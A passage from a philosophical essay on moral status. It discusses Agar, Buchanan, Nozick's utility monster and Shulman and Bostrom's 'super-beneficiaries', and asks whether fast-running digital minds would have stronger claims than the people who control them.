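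Agar seems right that we should not create a class of beings who would be morally permitted to sacrifice us. But he has less reason to think that such beings are possible. The steps in moral status from stones to mice and from mice to people are only two cases, and they do not show that there is a third. We may be unable to imagine a higher capacity, but that is no evidence that one exists. If enhanced people claimed to have found one in themselves, we should trust that claim no more than a king's claim that kings matter more than other people.

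None of these philosophers bases status on power. Even if McMahan and Agar are right, a being's status depends on its mental capacities, not its ability to get what it wants. The shepherd in Plato's story did not count for more when he wore his ring. If status did depend on mental capacity, however, someone rich enough to buy a better brain could buy higher status, and a brilliant but wicked angel would count for more than a kind carpenter. People who find this hard to accept have a reason to prefer Buchanan's threshold, on which the angel and the carpenter have equal status regardless of knowledge or kindness.

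In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguished minds with higher moral status from "super-beneficiaries", which would get much more well-being than people do out of the same resources. Super-beneficiaries that run on computers might think faster, feel more intensely or cost very little to keep alive. If a digital mind ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, an hour of pain by our clocks would last nearly six weeks for it. It would have an enormous interest in ending that pain even if its moral status were the same as ours.

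If the only goal were to maximise total well-being, people might have to give nearly everything to such minds. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had used a similar example, the "utility monster", to object to utilitarianism in 1974. Shulman and Bostrom suggested a compromise in which digital minds would receive 99.99 per cent of the world's resources and human beings would keep 0.01 per cent. Total well-being would be almost as high as it could be, and people could still be very well off, provided that digital minds had first made the world vastly richer.

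These minds might have no power at all. A program that suffers for what feels like six weeks while its owner is at lunch cannot even ask him to switch it off. If the people in the teenager's computer run that fast, some of them have stronger claims to her attention than she has to theirs. She could ignore those claims for as long as she liked, but her power over the switch doesn't give her a right to rule them or be worshipped by them, or a higher moral status.
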